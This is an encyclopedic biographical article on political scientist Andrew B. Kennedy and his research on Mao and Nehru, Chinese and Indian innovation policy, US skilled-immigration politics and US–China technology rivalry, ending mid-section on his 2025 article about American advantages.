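# Andrew B. Kennedy, scholar of Chinese and Indian technology policy

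## Education, early career and the study of Mao and Nehru, to 2012

Andrew B. Kennedy is a political scientist who writes about China, India and the United States. He is an associate professor at the Crawford School of Public Policy at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. He has written three books: a comparison of the foreign policies of Mao Zedong and Jawaharlal Nehru, a study of America's dealings with China and India in global research, and a history of the ideas behind Chinese science policy (2026). In all three, he examines how the beliefs and politics of large states shape their pursuit of power and technology.

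Before about 2013, Kennedy wrote about war and diplomacy. He was mainly interested in why some leaders attempt things that their country's position seems to rule out. Two terms matter mainly for his later books. Science, technology and innovation (STI) policy is what a government does to fund, direct and encourage research and the making of new products. Research intensity is a country's spending on research and development as a share of its gross domestic product (GDP).

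### From psychology to international politics

Kennedy earned his first degree, in psychology, from Duke University, graduating summa cum laude according to the author's note to his *The International Ambitions of Mao and Nehru*. He also holds a master's in law and diplomacy from the Fletcher School, the graduate school of international affairs at Tufts University. Before becoming an academic, he worked in Asia and Washington, though accounts of that period differ slightly. *Andrew B. Kennedy*, a profile published by the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Advanced Study of India, where he was a visiting scholar in early 2013, describes him as a journalist and consultant in Taipei, Hong Kong, Beijing and Washington. The author's note to his *Rebellious Follower* (2026) omits Taipei and adds teaching.

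Kennedy finished his doctorate in Harvard's Department of Government in 2007. His dissertation, "Dreams Undeferred: Mao, Nehru, and the Strategic Choices of Rising Powers", won Harvard's Edward M. Chase Prize for work on a subject related to world peace. The prize was worth $6,000, according to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *2007–2008 Student Prize Recipients*. He then held postdoctoral posts at Princeton and Harvard. The Belfer Center's seminar notice *China's Emerging Energy Security Debate* lists him as a Princeton-Harvard China and the World fellow at Harvard's Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies. He has been at the Crawford School of Public Policy since 2010, according to the school's *POGO welcomes new head of program*, which announced his later appointment to lead its Policy and Governance program.

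### Why leaders shove back

The dissertation grew into *The International Ambitions of Mao and Nehru*, which Cambridge University Press printed at the very end of 2011 and Kennedy dates to 2012. The book opens with the Persian king Darius III offering Alexander territory and an alliance in 331 BC. Darius had the bigger army, and Alexander's most senior general advised him to accept. Alexander refused, won at Gaugamela and took the empire.

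Kennedy uses the story in his *Introduction* (2011) to challenge a common view in international relations that the balance of power, along with international norms and institutions, sets leaders' options, so that it hardly matters who the leader is. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of this school, wrote that structures "shape and shove" states. Kennedy agrees, but argues that leaders can push back. He gives modern evidence in the theory chapter, *National Efficacy Beliefs and Foreign Policy* (2011), where he reports that states have started wars against significantly stronger adversaries at least 11 times since the Second World War.

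That count also helps to clarify what Kennedy means by a "bold" or "ambitious" policy, terms he does not use as praise. In his sense, a leader is bold when he tries to improve his state's position despite unfavorable international circumstances. A leader can do this on the battlefield, by taking on a stronger state or coalition, or through diplomacy, by pressing for forms of cooperation that are unlikely under the existing order.

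Kennedy argues that some leaders try because of their national efficacy beliefs. *The Debate Continues*, a review by a former Indian diplomat (Rangachari 2012), quotes his definition of these beliefs as "convictions about the ability of one's state to accomplish specific military and diplomatic tasks". The concept applies to the state what psychologists call self-efficacy, a person's confidence in doing a particular kind of thing, as distinct from general self-esteem. Because the beliefs concern specific tasks, a leader may have a strong sense of martial efficacy (confidence in what the country can do by fighting) and a weak sense of moral efficacy (confidence in what it can do by diplomacy and moral persuasion), or the other way round.

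This makes the theory more specific than a claim that confident leaders take risks, because it predicts where a leader will be bold and where he will be cautious. Mao should take risks in war and be cautious in negotiations, and Nehru should do the opposite.

### Where the beliefs came from

According to Kennedy, Mao and Nehru each learned their confidence on the way to power. His *Conclusion* (2012) contrasts their experience. Mao had come through a series of daunting military challenges during the Chinese Revolution but had much less of a record in diplomacy. Nehru had spent decades in a movement that relied on negotiation and nonviolent protest, and he had no military experience.

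To test whether the type of revolution alone could explain Mao's and Nehru's beliefs, with violent revolutions producing warriors and peaceful ones producing diplomats, Kennedy compares each man with a colleague from the same movement. Liu Shaoqi did not come to share Mao's faith in fighting, and Vallabhbhai Patel, Nehru's deputy prime minister, did not come to share Nehru's faith in moral persuasion. Kennedy's *Gandhi's Dissimilar Disciples* (2012) opens with Gandhi's remark of January 1948 about his followers Nehru and Patel: "Jawahar is a thinker, Sardar a doer." (Sardar, meaning chief, was Patel's title.) Kennedy attributes the differences within each pair to background, personality and the way each man interpreted his experiences.

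The comparison rules out a simple national explanation, because two men could draw different lessons from the same revolution. The theory is therefore incomplete without an explanation of why one of them interpreted events as he did. Personality and background are plausible explanations, but they are harder to establish than a list of battles won.

For Mao, at least, Kennedy had traced the process over time in *Can the Weak Defeat the Strong?* (2008), an article in *The China Quarterly* on Mao's military thinking in Yan'an, the Communists' wartime base. Kennedy found that Mao was fairly cautious in his military aims for much of the Yan'an period. His confidence rose considerably only towards the end, after his forces did well against the Nationalist offensive of 1946. Mao's ideology could also have made him confident, since he believed history was on his side, but it was in place well before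 then and cannot on its own explain the timing. This is probably Kennedy's best evidence that experience came first, since it shows one man's belief changing with events.

### Mao in Korea

The book relies more on the Korean War than on any other Chinese case. Kennedy's *Mao's Adventure in Korea* (2011) begins with China's weakness. Industrial production had fallen by half between 1936 and 1949, and heavy industry by 70 percent. The grain harvest was down 22 percent and cotton 48 percent. Mao estimated that more than 400,000 "bandits" were still at large in mid-1950. The leadership knew that China was no match for the United States or the Soviet Union. Mao had spent part of the previous winter in Moscow, where he secured an alliance and a five-year loan of $300 million.

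In October 1950, North Korea, China's neighbour and ally, was collapsing before American-led forces. Mao pressed for China to enter the war, although the balance of power alone would have favoured staying out. "Didn't we beat enemies with superior equipment in all of them?" he asked on October 5, referring to the wars his party had already fought. This is close to a textbook statement of martial efficacy, since Mao was inferring from past victories that China could beat a better-equipped enemy again.

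Other scholars have explained the intervention differently. Allen Whiting's *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960), which Kennedy cites, treated it largely as a defensive response to hostile troops approaching the border. Chen Jian's later work put more weight on Mao's revolutionary aims. The defensive explanation is harder for Kennedy to answer, because any Chinese leader, whatever his beliefs, might have fought to keep an American army off the Yalu River. Kennedy replies that Liu and other leaders facing the same army objected to intervening, and he concludes that a leader with less martial confidence would have kept China out.

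The objections are good evidence that the situation did not dictate the choice, but weaker evidence about what did. A colleague who opposes a war may doubt that it can succeed, or he may think that rebuilding a ruined economy comes first. The chapter's sources include a telegram of October 1950 telling Stalin that China would send troops and another, relayed by the Soviet ambassador, saying that it would not do so for the moment. Most historians now think that Mao never sent the first. He seems to have wavered before his confidence decided the matter, and the argument is more convincing in that form than as an account of a man who never doubted.

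The second half of the case concerns diplomacy. By early 1951 Chinese forces had driven their opponents far south and were overextended. Kennedy argues that Mao then passed up a "golden opportunity" to open negotiations with the United States. Mao expected much from further fighting and little from talks. He thus lost a chance to rest his troops and, in Kennedy's judgment, to end the war on better terms than he eventually got.

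Kennedy's distinction between martial and diplomatic confidence partly explains Mao's behavior. It accounts for why he could be reckless in October and guarded in January. But Kennedy compares Mao with an imagined leader who would "almost certainly" have seized the opening, and that leader has both more diplomatic confidence and less martial confidence than Mao. Because both differ, the comparison cannot show which one mattered. Mao may have distrusted negotiation, or he may just have thought that he was winning.

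### Nehru and Kashmir

Nehru faced his test within months of independence. Partition had split British India into India and Pakistan; more than 17 million people may have tried to cross between them, and well over a million may have died. In October 1947, after fighters from Pakistan invaded the princely state of Jammu and Kashmir, its maharaja joined it to India, and Indian troops flew in. Brookings' *Impasse at the United Nations* (2009), an account independent of Kennedy's, describes the weeks that followed. India's governor general, Lord Mountbatten, had promised that Kashmir's people would decide on accession once the invaders had gone. The two governments exchanged angry cables. Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, wrote to both sides because the British feared all-out war.

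*Nehru's Misstep in Kashmir* (2011) opens with Nehru's statement on December 30, 1947, that India could produce facts "which will satisfy world opinion". He chose to take the Kashmir dispute to the United Nations, and India filed its complaint with the Security Council at the turn of the year. The Council declined to treat Pakistan simply as an aggressor, and in April 1948 it recommended a plebiscite, which has never taken place.

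The case contrasts with Korea, where China attacked although it was the weaker side. India was the stronger side, with the larger army, but Nehru was reluctant to widen the war into Pakistan and expected a good case to persuade the UN Security Council, whose members had interests of their own. Kennedy attributes both the reluctance and the expectation to national efficacy beliefs, which in his theory guide policy even when they are wrong. The chapter's title gives his verdict on the result.

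British influence complicates this, because Mountbatten had been urging a role for the United Nations since November and the idea was not Nehru's alone. A defender of Kennedy could answer that someone with Patel's outlook might have rejected the same advice, and that Nehru's belief that he would win is what needs explaining. That seems fair, though it makes the belief one cause among several.

### The book's reception

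Two more chapters, "Persistent Pugnacity" and "Determined Diplomacy", extend the argument beyond the first years in office. The cases include Vietnam and the 1962 border war, in which China defeated India. The ANU lists reviews in a dozen publications, and the reception was mostly favourable. Manjeet Pardesi, in *Perspectives on Politics*, called the book theoretically innovative and said that no scholar of Chinese or Indian foreign policy in the period could ignore its case studies. Robert Anderson, in *Pacific Affairs*, liked the close contrast of two men whom scholars usually study separately, and had already assigned the book to undergraduates. Both assessments come from extracts that the publisher printed alongside the book, and the publisher had no reason to include criticism.

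Melissa Cyrill, in *Strategic Analysis*, found the concept useful as a tool for future research but referred to the book's "narrow focus" on two iconic leaders. The point deserves more weight than she gave it. A leader can be confident in war, in diplomacy, in both or in neither. Mao was confident in one and Nehru in the other, so the main comparison lacks the "both" and "neither" cases that would show whether the two beliefs really operate separately.

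Rangachari, writing fifty years after the 1962 border war, began by asking more bluntly whether the war and the distrust it left behind really came about because Mao believed in force and Nehru in persuasion. That is a lot to attribute to two men's convictions. By the time of the war, both had been in office for well over a decade, long enough to learn new lessons, and their countries had a real territorial dispute.

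A later study of Nehru lends some support to this doubt. Mahesh Shankar's *Introduction for The Reputational Imperative* examines the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai's visit to New Delhi in April 1960. A bargain was available in which India would concede in the western sector of the border, where its own officials had long thought its legal claim weak, and China would give up its claims in the east, which India considered vital. Shankar attributes Nehru's refusal to concern for reputation, the fear of what others would conclude from a concession. Kennedy's theory can explain the refusal, since a man sure of his powers of persuasion may hold out for everything, but it could have explained acceptance just as easily, as a bold act of diplomacy. Nehru's strong sense of moral efficacy is a reason to expect that he would rely on talks, but it gives much less basis for predicting what terms he would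 accept.

### Early articles on security and energy

Alongside the book, Kennedy wrote articles on more current questions, often with the same interest in what people in government believe. The earliest of these articles, *China's perceptions of U.S. intentions toward Taiwan*, appeared in *Asian Survey* in April 2007. He reported that few Chinese observers thought Washington wanted formal independence for Taiwan, but a sizable majority thought it was keeping the island separate to check China's rise. He judged the majority view destabilizing and too pessimistic, and advised Washington to work to correct it.

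Kennedy next wrote about energy, publishing *China's New Energy-Security Debate* in the journal *Survival* in 2010, when China's demand for oil was worrying other governments. Chinese officials had traditionally worried most about rising imports and had distrusted international markets. Kennedy described how prominent Chinese analysts had begun to challenge these views. Some argued for more engagement with markets and institutions, while others said that the faults of China's own energy system were a bigger danger than dependence on foreigners.

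The most debated of the articles was Kennedy's *India's Nuclear Odyssey*, published in the fall 2011 issue of *International Security*. Kennedy examined why India, which had explored nuclear weapons in the 1960s and 1970s, became a nuclear power only in the 1990s. He argued that in the earlier decades India had sought and received implicit support from the superpowers against China, which made a bomb less urgent. In the late 1980s Soviet support waned and Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's diplomatic initiatives failed, and India built a de facto arsenal. During the 1990s the outside backing disappeared, further diplomacy achieved little, and India made its capability overt. Kennedy thought it was not enough to point, as was common, to the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which favoured the bomb and was in office when India tested in 1998.

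This explanation is more conventional than the one in the book. Leaders respond to the protection available to them, much as Waltz would expect, and their personal histories hardly matter. Kennedy evidently did not think that beliefs explain everything, and he explained the bomb mostly by circumstances. Gaurav Kampani, Karthika Sasikumar and Jason Stone disputed the article in the same journal a year later, and Kennedy answered them in *Debating India's Pathway to Nuclearization* (2012).

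## China and India as late innovators, and America's response, 2013 to 2018

Kennedy turned to technology policy in earnest in 2013. The Australian Research Council gave him a *Discovery Early Career Researcher Award* of A$355,015 over the six years to March 2019 for a project called "The search for technology and power in China and India". The project started from the observation that in the previous decade China had tried to become more self-reliant in technology, while India had looked for partners abroad. Kennedy took up the same theme in *Techno-nationalism in the Rise of China and India*, a talk for Harvard's Mittal South Asia Institute. Mao and Nehru had both wanted to reduce their countries' dependence on outsiders, so the later divergence needed explaining.

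In *Powerhouses or pretenders?*, a 2015 review essay for *The Pacific Review*, Kennedy sorted scholars of the two countries into those who were impressed by the countries' progress, those who were not, and those who were more or less undecided. One skeptic, the political scientist Michael Beckley, had written in 2012 of China's "technological stagnation". Kennedy's next article offered a way to judge between these views.

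### What a late innovator has to do

A late innovator is a country that has learned to adopt others' technology quickly and is now trying to lead in creating its own. In *Slouching Tiger, Roaring Dragon* (2016), Kennedy uses Alice Amsden and Ted Tschang's account of what separates leaders from followers. Leading economies do basic research, which seeks knowledge for wholly new products, and applied research, which works out new products on paper. Followers mostly do development, which means engineering prototypes and getting them ready for the factory. To move up, a country needs more people with doctorates, more patience and much more money.

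South Korea managed this better than Brazil. By 2011 it was spending over 4 percent of GDP on research and development (R&D), compared with about 1.2 percent in Brazil. Its companies also put a quarter or more of their R&D money into basic and applied research. Only about 26 percent of Brazil's scientists worked in business, compared with nearly 80 percent of South Korea's.

Kennedy argues that governments in this position must get firms to spend more on R&D, and a larger share of it on research, through tax breaks, doctoral training and stronger patent protection. Weak protection helps a country copy, but it gives firms little reason to invent. Governments must also stop deciding what the research is about. While a country is catching up, its officials can see what to back because richer countries have already built it, but at the frontier they have to guess.

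The other danger is patron–client ties, in which officials give research money to people with connections rather than those with the best work. Such ties harm any developing economy, but Kennedy thinks they do the most harm in a country trying to become a leader, because new ideas often come from newcomers, who have no connections.

Kennedy argues that the globalization of innovation, meaning the spread of research across borders through students, skilled migrants and companies' foreign laboratories, leaves these tasks unchanged but makes them more important. As companies moved research abroad, the share of American firms' overseas R&D that went outside Europe and Japan rose from 17 percent in 1990 to 35 percent in 2012. If a country trains enough researchers and its own firms invest, it can learn from the foreign laboratories. Otherwise, foreign companies hire away its few good people and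 do their most valuable work elsewhere.

### How China and India compared

Kennedy's figures, mostly from UNESCO and the US National Science Foundation, favor China on nearly every measure.

| Measure | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| R&D spending, adjusted for purchasing power | about $30 billion (2000) to $183 billion (2011) | just under $14 billion (2000) to just over $32 billion (2011) |
| Research intensity (R&D as a share of GDP) | 0.9% (2000) to 1.84% (2011) | 0.74% (2000) to 0.81% (2011) |
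| Share of R&D that businesses carried out, 2011 | nearly 76% | 35% |
| Share of R&D spent on basic and applied research | 22% (2000) to 16% (2012) | 46% (1999) to 38% (2009) |
| New science and engineering doctorates a year | 7,766 (2000) to 31,410 (2010) | 5,441 (2000) to 12,356 (2010) |
| Share of the world's science and engineering articles | 3.4% (2001) to 10.9% (2011) | 1.7% (2001) to 2.7% (2011) |
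| Growth in patents held in the US, Europe and Japan together, 2001–2012 | 9.9 times | 1.8 times |

India's poverty explains only part of the gap. Its research intensity had hardly changed since 1990, although its income per head had more than quadrupled. India had a generous tax credit for R&D, but smaller firms were spending their time and money coping with regulation. China combined tax breaks with direct pressure on the managers of its large state-owned companies.

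China did worst on the share of its R&D that went to basic and applied research, which fell while Japan and South Korea typically stayed between 30 and 40 percent. Kennedy considers whether this happened because companies, which do less research than universities, had taken over most Chinese R&D. He doubts that this is a sufficient explanation, because companies were just as dominant in Japan and South Korea. India's 38 percent looks better than it was, since it mostly reflected the government's large role in Indian R&D, and a country can apparently score well on this measure because its companies do little R&D.

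To measure results, Kennedy counted inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan, because he distrusted China's domestic patents. The Chinese government rewarded people for filing those, and by one estimate examiners spent an average of 2.5 days on each application, compared with 18 in the United States. Patents in all three foreign markets are costly to get and harder to fake. China had nearly 1,000 of these inventions in 2012, and the United States had 12,722. As Kennedy acknowledges, employees of foreign companies produced most of them in both China and India, so China's 9.9-fold rise partly reflects multinationals' work there. The pattern is similar but less dramatic for patents held by Chinese and Indian firms themselves, with Chinese firms holding more than twice as many American patents as Indian firms.

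By this point China had more international research connections than India, which undercut the project's original contrast between a self-reliant China and a collaborative India. Of the 500 multinationals that spent most on R&D, 385 had research centers in China and 228 had them in India. Chinese organizations had formed nearly twice as many cross-border research alliances as Indian ones. India's connections also had greater drawbacks, because multinational laboratories offered up to ten times what its government laboratories paid and routinely hired the best people. From 2010, however, American firms spent more on R&D in India than in China, and Kennedy suspected that industrial espionage was putting them off China.

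### The megaprojects

China's government had done much less well at giving up control. In 2006 it issued a 15-year science plan with 16 "megaprojects", from lunar exploration to genetically modified organisms. Prominent economists had warned officials against choosing technologies, and eminent scientists had asked for open competition and peer review, but officials kept control. Megaproject funding grew from less than $1 billion in 2008 to more than $8 billion in 2014.

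Kennedy's account of favoritism draws on a 2010 description by two Chinese scientists, Shi Yigong and Rao Yi. Officials appointed a committee of experts, usually scientists they already favored. The committee wrote the application guidelines, often to suit well-connected laboratories. In response, other researchers put their energy into getting to know officials. The National Natural Science Foundation awarded its smaller grants on merit, so the favoritism was concentrated in larger grants.

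Kennedy sees the same pattern in industry. Large companies under the central government played a leading role in the megaproject consortia. In 2010 they accounted for over a quarter of national R&D spending but only 9 percent of domestic patent applications and 6 percent of patents granted. Huawei, which started without central government investment, took part in the megaprojects but complained that the rules limited its work with foreign firms.

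This is decent evidence of favoritism but weaker evidence that the megaprojects failed, since patent counts are a poor measure of a lunar probe's success, and an oil company may do useful research that it never patents. The comparison with India does not help much either, because on Kennedy's own account neither government had really stopped directing research. It shows that raising R&D spending is beneficial, but not what happens when a government stops directing research. Kennedy relies on other scholars' studies of places such as Japan, Taiwan and Israel for evidence of the benefits of doing so.

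### Did the state have to retreat?

Kennedy was finishing the article when the Chinese government announced "Made in China 2025", a plan to modernize manufacturing. In the official notice, it promised that the market would lead, but also listed ten areas for breakthroughs and set targets for 2020 and 2025. Kennedy concluded that the government was "still clinging to its role in directing national innovation".

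China became more innovative while its leaders kept firm political control. Kennedy had reported that China ranked 29th in the 2014 Global Innovation Index. In 2025 it entered the top ten, overtaking France, Germany and Japan, as the political scientist Jennifer Lind points out in Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025). Lind argues that by combining control with selective openness, China's leaders avoided a choice scholars used to think autocrats faced, between keeping control, which would stifle innovation, and relaxing it, which might bring them down. They paid for education, let scientists and students travel, and tolerated a large private sector.

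Much of this is compatible with Kennedy's views. He never said that an authoritarian state could not innovate, and in 2016 he rejected Beckley's talk of stagnation. Lind's list of what China did right overlaps with his list of what late innovators should do. The leading companies she cites include Huawei, the electric-car maker BYD and the battery maker CATL, none of which is a central state enterprise of the kind he criticized. But he wrote that successful transitions "involve a retreating state", which is hard to reconcile with a decade in which state ambition and success both grew.

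Whether the Chinese government had picked an industry is also a poor guide to how that industry did. Lin (2025), in testimony to a US congressional commission on China, judged China to be ahead in four of twelve key technologies and credited its strength in manufacturing. CSIS's *Tech Edge* (2026) notes that China still cannot produce a certified jet engine or compete in high-end machine tools. Aerospace equipment and computer-controlled tools were on the "Made in China 2025" list, so state backing was not enough. But electric cars were also on an official list, in 2010, and China is now a world leader in them.

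China has not shifted its R&D spending towards research either. By 2023 it was spending about 2.6 percent of GDP on R&D, but basic and applied research still received only about 18 percent of that, little more than in 2012. Kennedy treated this shift as part of becoming a leader, but China seems to have become one in several industries without it. This is probably because much of the innovation in batteries or cars happens close to the factory, though jet engines may depend more on research.

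His point about waste has held up better. The 2016 article says that patron–client ties limit how efficiently money turns into innovation. A country that spends enough can still win despite that inefficiency. Chatham House reports a similar argument from critics, who say that Chinese innovation has yet to raise productivity and that firms are fighting over shrinking profits. Nobody knows how much further China would have got with peer review and fewer megaprojects.

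One of Kennedy's own footnotes contains the best amendment to his thesis. Sung-Young Kim, studying mobile broadcasting in South Korea, had suggested that governments might not need to retreat if they built specialized agencies with real expertise. Kennedy thought this was too much to expect of most governments. Kim's suggestion may still describe parts of the Chinese state better than retreat does, and Kennedy has moved partway toward it. In 2016 he criticized the megaproject consortia for favoring state companies. Kennedy (2025), in *America's Advantages*, describes China's rise as "nothing short of remarkable" and includes the government's hundreds of new "innovation consortia" in his account of it. In his latest book, he calls the approach guided innovation.

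### *The Conflicted Superpower*

China and India gained from global research partly because the United States let them. American universities trained their students, and American companies hired their engineers and built laboratories in Beijing and Bangalore. In *The Conflicted Superpower* (2018), Kennedy asks why Washington was much more welcoming in some of these areas than in others. His research included interviews with 72 people in the three countries. He concludes that US policy was "more erratic than strategic" because it came out of domestic fights rather than planning.

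In these fights, technology firms and research universities, which Kennedy calls the high-tech community, nearly always want openness. Their opponents vary, and Kennedy argues in the book that the opposition determines how open policy will be. He tests this argument with three case studies.

In 1990, Congress capped the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers, at 65,000 a year. It raised the cap to 115,000 and then 195,000 during the technology boom, then let it fall back to 65,000 for 2004, soon adding 20,000 places for people with advanced American degrees. Kennedy calls this "the swinging door". Labor unions opposed the increases and generally lost. Then citizen groups that wanted less immigration became much more active, and the technology industry stopped winning. In *The Politics of Skilled Immigration*, Kennedy argues that other scholars had focused on the struggle between capital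 and labor and overlooked the one between capital and citizen groups.

One plausible reason citizen groups succeeded where unions had failed is that a union worried about wages can settle for rules about wages, while a group that wants fewer immigrants has little to bargain over. Skilled visas also became tied to broader bills on undocumented immigrants, and Latino advocates, who were allies of the industry, resisted attempts to pass the popular visa measures separately.

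Foreign students had a much easier time. Security agencies wanted tighter control after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and student visas dipped, but universities soon restored access because hardly anyone organized to oppose them. By the mid-2010s the government was issuing over 640,000 F-1 student visas a year, 43 percent to Chinese students and 12 percent to Indians. Peters cites these figures from the book in *The Conflicted Superpower*, a review for the US Air Force's *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, and adds that students, unlike H-1B workers, do not compete directly for jobs.

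The last case is offshoring, the movement of work to other countries, and Kennedy finds that the United States was "mostly" open to it. Companies wanted to put laboratories wherever they liked. Unions objected, and politicians proposed restrictions, most of which the companies defeated. Kirkus Reviews' *The Conflicted Superpower* reports that citizen groups again mattered more than labor did. The evidence is less direct here because the political anger was about job losses in general, and research laboratories were a small part of that.

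Kennedy also considers whether government strategy, public opinion or inertia could explain the pattern. Inertia is the most serious alternative, because when Congress does nothing, the H-1B cap keeps numbers low while student visas remain uncapped. A well-organized minority therefore had a much easier task with the H-1B, since it only had to stop a bill. With three cases, it is difficult to tell how much of the difference came from the opponents and how much from the existing rules.

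Reviewers who wrote for policymakers liked the book. Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review and praised its clarity. Peters also recommended it, but thought it often read like a "play-by-play of political machinations" and wanted to know about flows in the other direction, such as Americans studying abroad. The harshest review, Gosain's (2018) *The Conflicted Superpower* in the *Journal of Scientometric Research*, was written from an Indian perspective. Gosain found Kennedy's idea of innovation narrow and his cases poorly matched, and complained that he treated each opponent as acting alone when opponents might combine. The complaint about matching is fair, for the reason given above. A Chinese translation of the book appeared in 2021.

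### American openness since 2018

In the book, published during Donald Trump's first term, Kennedy wondered whether hostility to immigration would fade after Trump left office. It did not fade for long. Congress left the basic H-1B cap alone under Joe Biden, and in September 2025 Trump, back in office, imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad. Indians had the most to lose because they receive most of these visas. This roughly fits Kennedy's theory, since the groups that had blocked a higher cap from outside government now had allies in the White House, and the technology companies could not stop them.

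In 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that the US government believed supported China's military modernization, and Biden kept the ban. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. *Race for the Future* (2025), an opinion article in the Virginia Review of Politics, warned that new immigration restrictions threatened a system in which more than 46 percent of people who earned science and engineering doctorates in 2021 were foreign-born.

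National security officials, rather than unions or citizen groups, were the main force behind the measures against Chinese students. They had also been the main force after 2001, but this time the universities did not fully restore access. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* attributes the wider decline in joint research to geopolitical tension, American fears of espionage and China's own wish to depend less on foreigners. Kennedy had considered government strategy as an explanation and given it a minor role. It now needs a larger one, at least for Chinese students, though the policy may be too inconsistent to call strategic, since by August 2025 Trump was talking about welcoming 600,000 of them.

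The restrictions also came from the president, whereas the book's main battles over skilled workers took place in Congress. Kennedy had stressed that a president could do little by executive order to admit more skilled workers. Keeping people out has proved easier, because a president can bar a group of students or charge a fee for a visa by proclamation but cannot raise the H-1B cap alone.

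## Writing on US–China technology rivalry, 2018 to 2025

US measures against Chinese students were part of a broader turn toward decoupling, the deliberate cutting of technology, investment and research links between two economies. Between 2018 and 2025, Kennedy wrote four journal articles on the rivalry behind this turn. The first offers an explanation of why the two countries came into conflict over technology, and the later ones focus increasingly on what the United States and its partners should do.

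### Why innovation causes conflict

Kennedy wrote the first article with Darren Lim, an ANU colleague who studies economic security, including how states use trade and technology to coerce one another. According to his ANU profile, *Darren Lim*, he trained in law and economics, worked as a corporate lawyer and as a researcher for the International Crisis Group, and joined ANU in 2015 with a doctorate from Princeton. He regularly advises governments and companies, according to the Lowy Institute's page on him, also titled *Darren Lim*.

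Kennedy and Lim (2018), in *The innovation imperative*, trace the rivalry to a rising state's need to innovate. Some of the ways such a state can get technology harm the leading state, which then responds.

Kennedy's other work helps explain why a late innovator's progress can harm or worry the leading state. As the late innovator catches up, it has less existing technology to adopt and has to create more. It can develop technology at home, acquire it openly through purchases, students and foreign laboratories, or steal it. Theft harms the leader most obviously. Openly acquired technology can also do harm because it may be used by the army or to monitor the population, a risk that Kennedy (2023) takes seriously in *The Resilience Requirement*. Even technology developed at home can worry the leader, since it may give the rising state power over supply chains.

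If this is right, better behavior by China, such as no longer stealing trade secrets, would not end the conflict, because Washington would still have reasons to worry.

*The Conflicted Superpower*, also published in 2018, explained American policy mostly by domestic politics, so Kennedy offered two rather different accounts of the same government that year. The book seems to suit the years when companies and universities usually got their way, and the article the years since, when security officials have had more say. But the article's general theory about leading states does not easily explain why Washington changed course around 2018 and not five years earlier, when China's rise was already obvious.

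Also in 2018, Kennedy argued in *China's Innovation Trajectories*, an article for the journal *Survival*, that different parts of China's innovation system were on different paths and that Chinese firms were still relatively weak. The point about firms soon became outdated, and by 2025 Kennedy was writing that more and more Chinese companies "not named Huawei" had become global leaders, among them BYD, CATL and the drone maker DJI. Even in 2018 it was risky to generalize about Chinese firms, because DJI already dominated the consumer drone market.

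### The case for resilience

By the time Kennedy returned to the subject in *Survival* in February 2023, the United States had gone much further. In late 2022 it had moved to limit China's access to advanced computing chips, work on supercomputers and ability to make advanced semiconductors.

Kennedy presents the choice between openness and restriction as a dilemma. Openness to China brings scientific knowledge and prosperity, and it keeps China dependent on the outside world in a way he calls constructive. It may also help the Chinese military and surveillance state. Restriction reduces those risks but gives up much of the benefit, leads China to pursue self-reliance more intensely, and may divide Washington from its partners.

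In this argument, China's dependence restrains it only while it believes that the supply will continue. A government that cuts off the supply to use its leverage gives China a strong reason not to depend on it again, so the government can threaten a cutoff more often than it can carry one out.

Kennedy made the point about Chinese companies more directly in a short essay based on the article, which Asia Times reprinted in 2023. He wrote that foreign restrictions give Chinese firms an incentive to cooperate with Beijing's "techno-nationalist projects". Firms have little reason to help a state program develop inferior chips when they can buy the best American ones. Huawei had complained about the rules of the megaprojects when it still had foreign suppliers, but American sanctions made it need the Chinese government's help far more.

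Kennedy advised keeping decoupling limited and investing much more in resilience, by which he meant the ability to bounce back from harmful actions or events. He divided resilience into absorbing threatening Chinese actions, adapting to China's growing strength, and transforming in response to it.

Absorbing an action means taking it without suffering damage, and Kennedy's main example is espionage. The United States and Australia lacked comprehensive privacy laws, which made it easier for a foreign government to find out about people in sensitive jobs and target them. The world had 4.7 million cybersecurity professionals in 2022 and needed another 3.4 million. Kennedy expected AI and quantum computing to make it easier for Chinese intelligence to capture and use foreign data. Their effect on using the data is probably more important, because an agency that steals millions of records still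 has to find the few that matter, and AI makes that search easier.

China's growing place in high-tech supply chains could give it leverage over other countries and more influence over how new technologies work. Democracies had responded with industrial policy, which Kennedy warned "can easily go wrong". He worried that the US government still had no systematic way to assess the country's technological strengths or examine the supply chains behind critical products.

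Kennedy uses "transformation" to mean more basic change, above all closer cooperation between like-minded countries. His example is Open RAN, a way of building the radio access network, which connects phones to the rest of a mobile network. An operator normally buys most of this equipment from one supplier, such as Huawei. Open RAN splits it into components that different companies can make, which might create alternatives to the Chinese suppliers. The United States, Britain and Japan backed the idea. But dozens of Chinese companies, including some under American trade restrictions, belonged to the alliance that wrote the technical standards, and Kennedy thought state-supported Chinese firms might become the leading suppliers. Washington had pledged $1.5 billion, which he reports has been called "a drop in the ocean".

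Open RAN shows how hard it is to separate the two sides. A standard is more useful when more companies adopt it, so its supporters have a reason to let in the firms they want to replace.

The argument's weakness is that resilience covers so much. Privacy law, chip subsidies and telecom standards address different problems at different costs, and a government that accepts Kennedy's advice still has to decide which to fund first. It is also hard to say what would count as evidence against the policy, because if a Chinese action harms a country, one can always say that the country should have been more resilient.

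The Australian Department of Defence supported the research for the *Survival* article under grant 2020-106-083. The Australian National University also lists Kennedy and Lim among seven co-investigators on a project led by A. Roberts that ran from June 2020 to February 2024. The grant probably paid for this project, since GrantConnect (2020), the Australian government's register of grants, records a similarly numbered Defence award, 106-088, that also began in June 2020. The match is not certain, because the university's entry names no funder and RegNet's *Grants*, from ANU's School of Regulation and Global Governance, shows that Anthea Roberts, Lim and several others on the team held other grants together.

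### Playing offense

*America's Advantages*, published in *The Washington Quarterly* in July 2025, begins with American strengths. The United States spent nearly $900 billion on R&D in 2022, and in 2023 it scored 99.9 out of 100 for collaboration between universities and industry in the Global Innovation Index. China was catching up despite a poor financial system and an increasingly unfriendly world. Its R&D spending was 83 percent of the American figure in 2021, and it produced more scientific publications than any other country.

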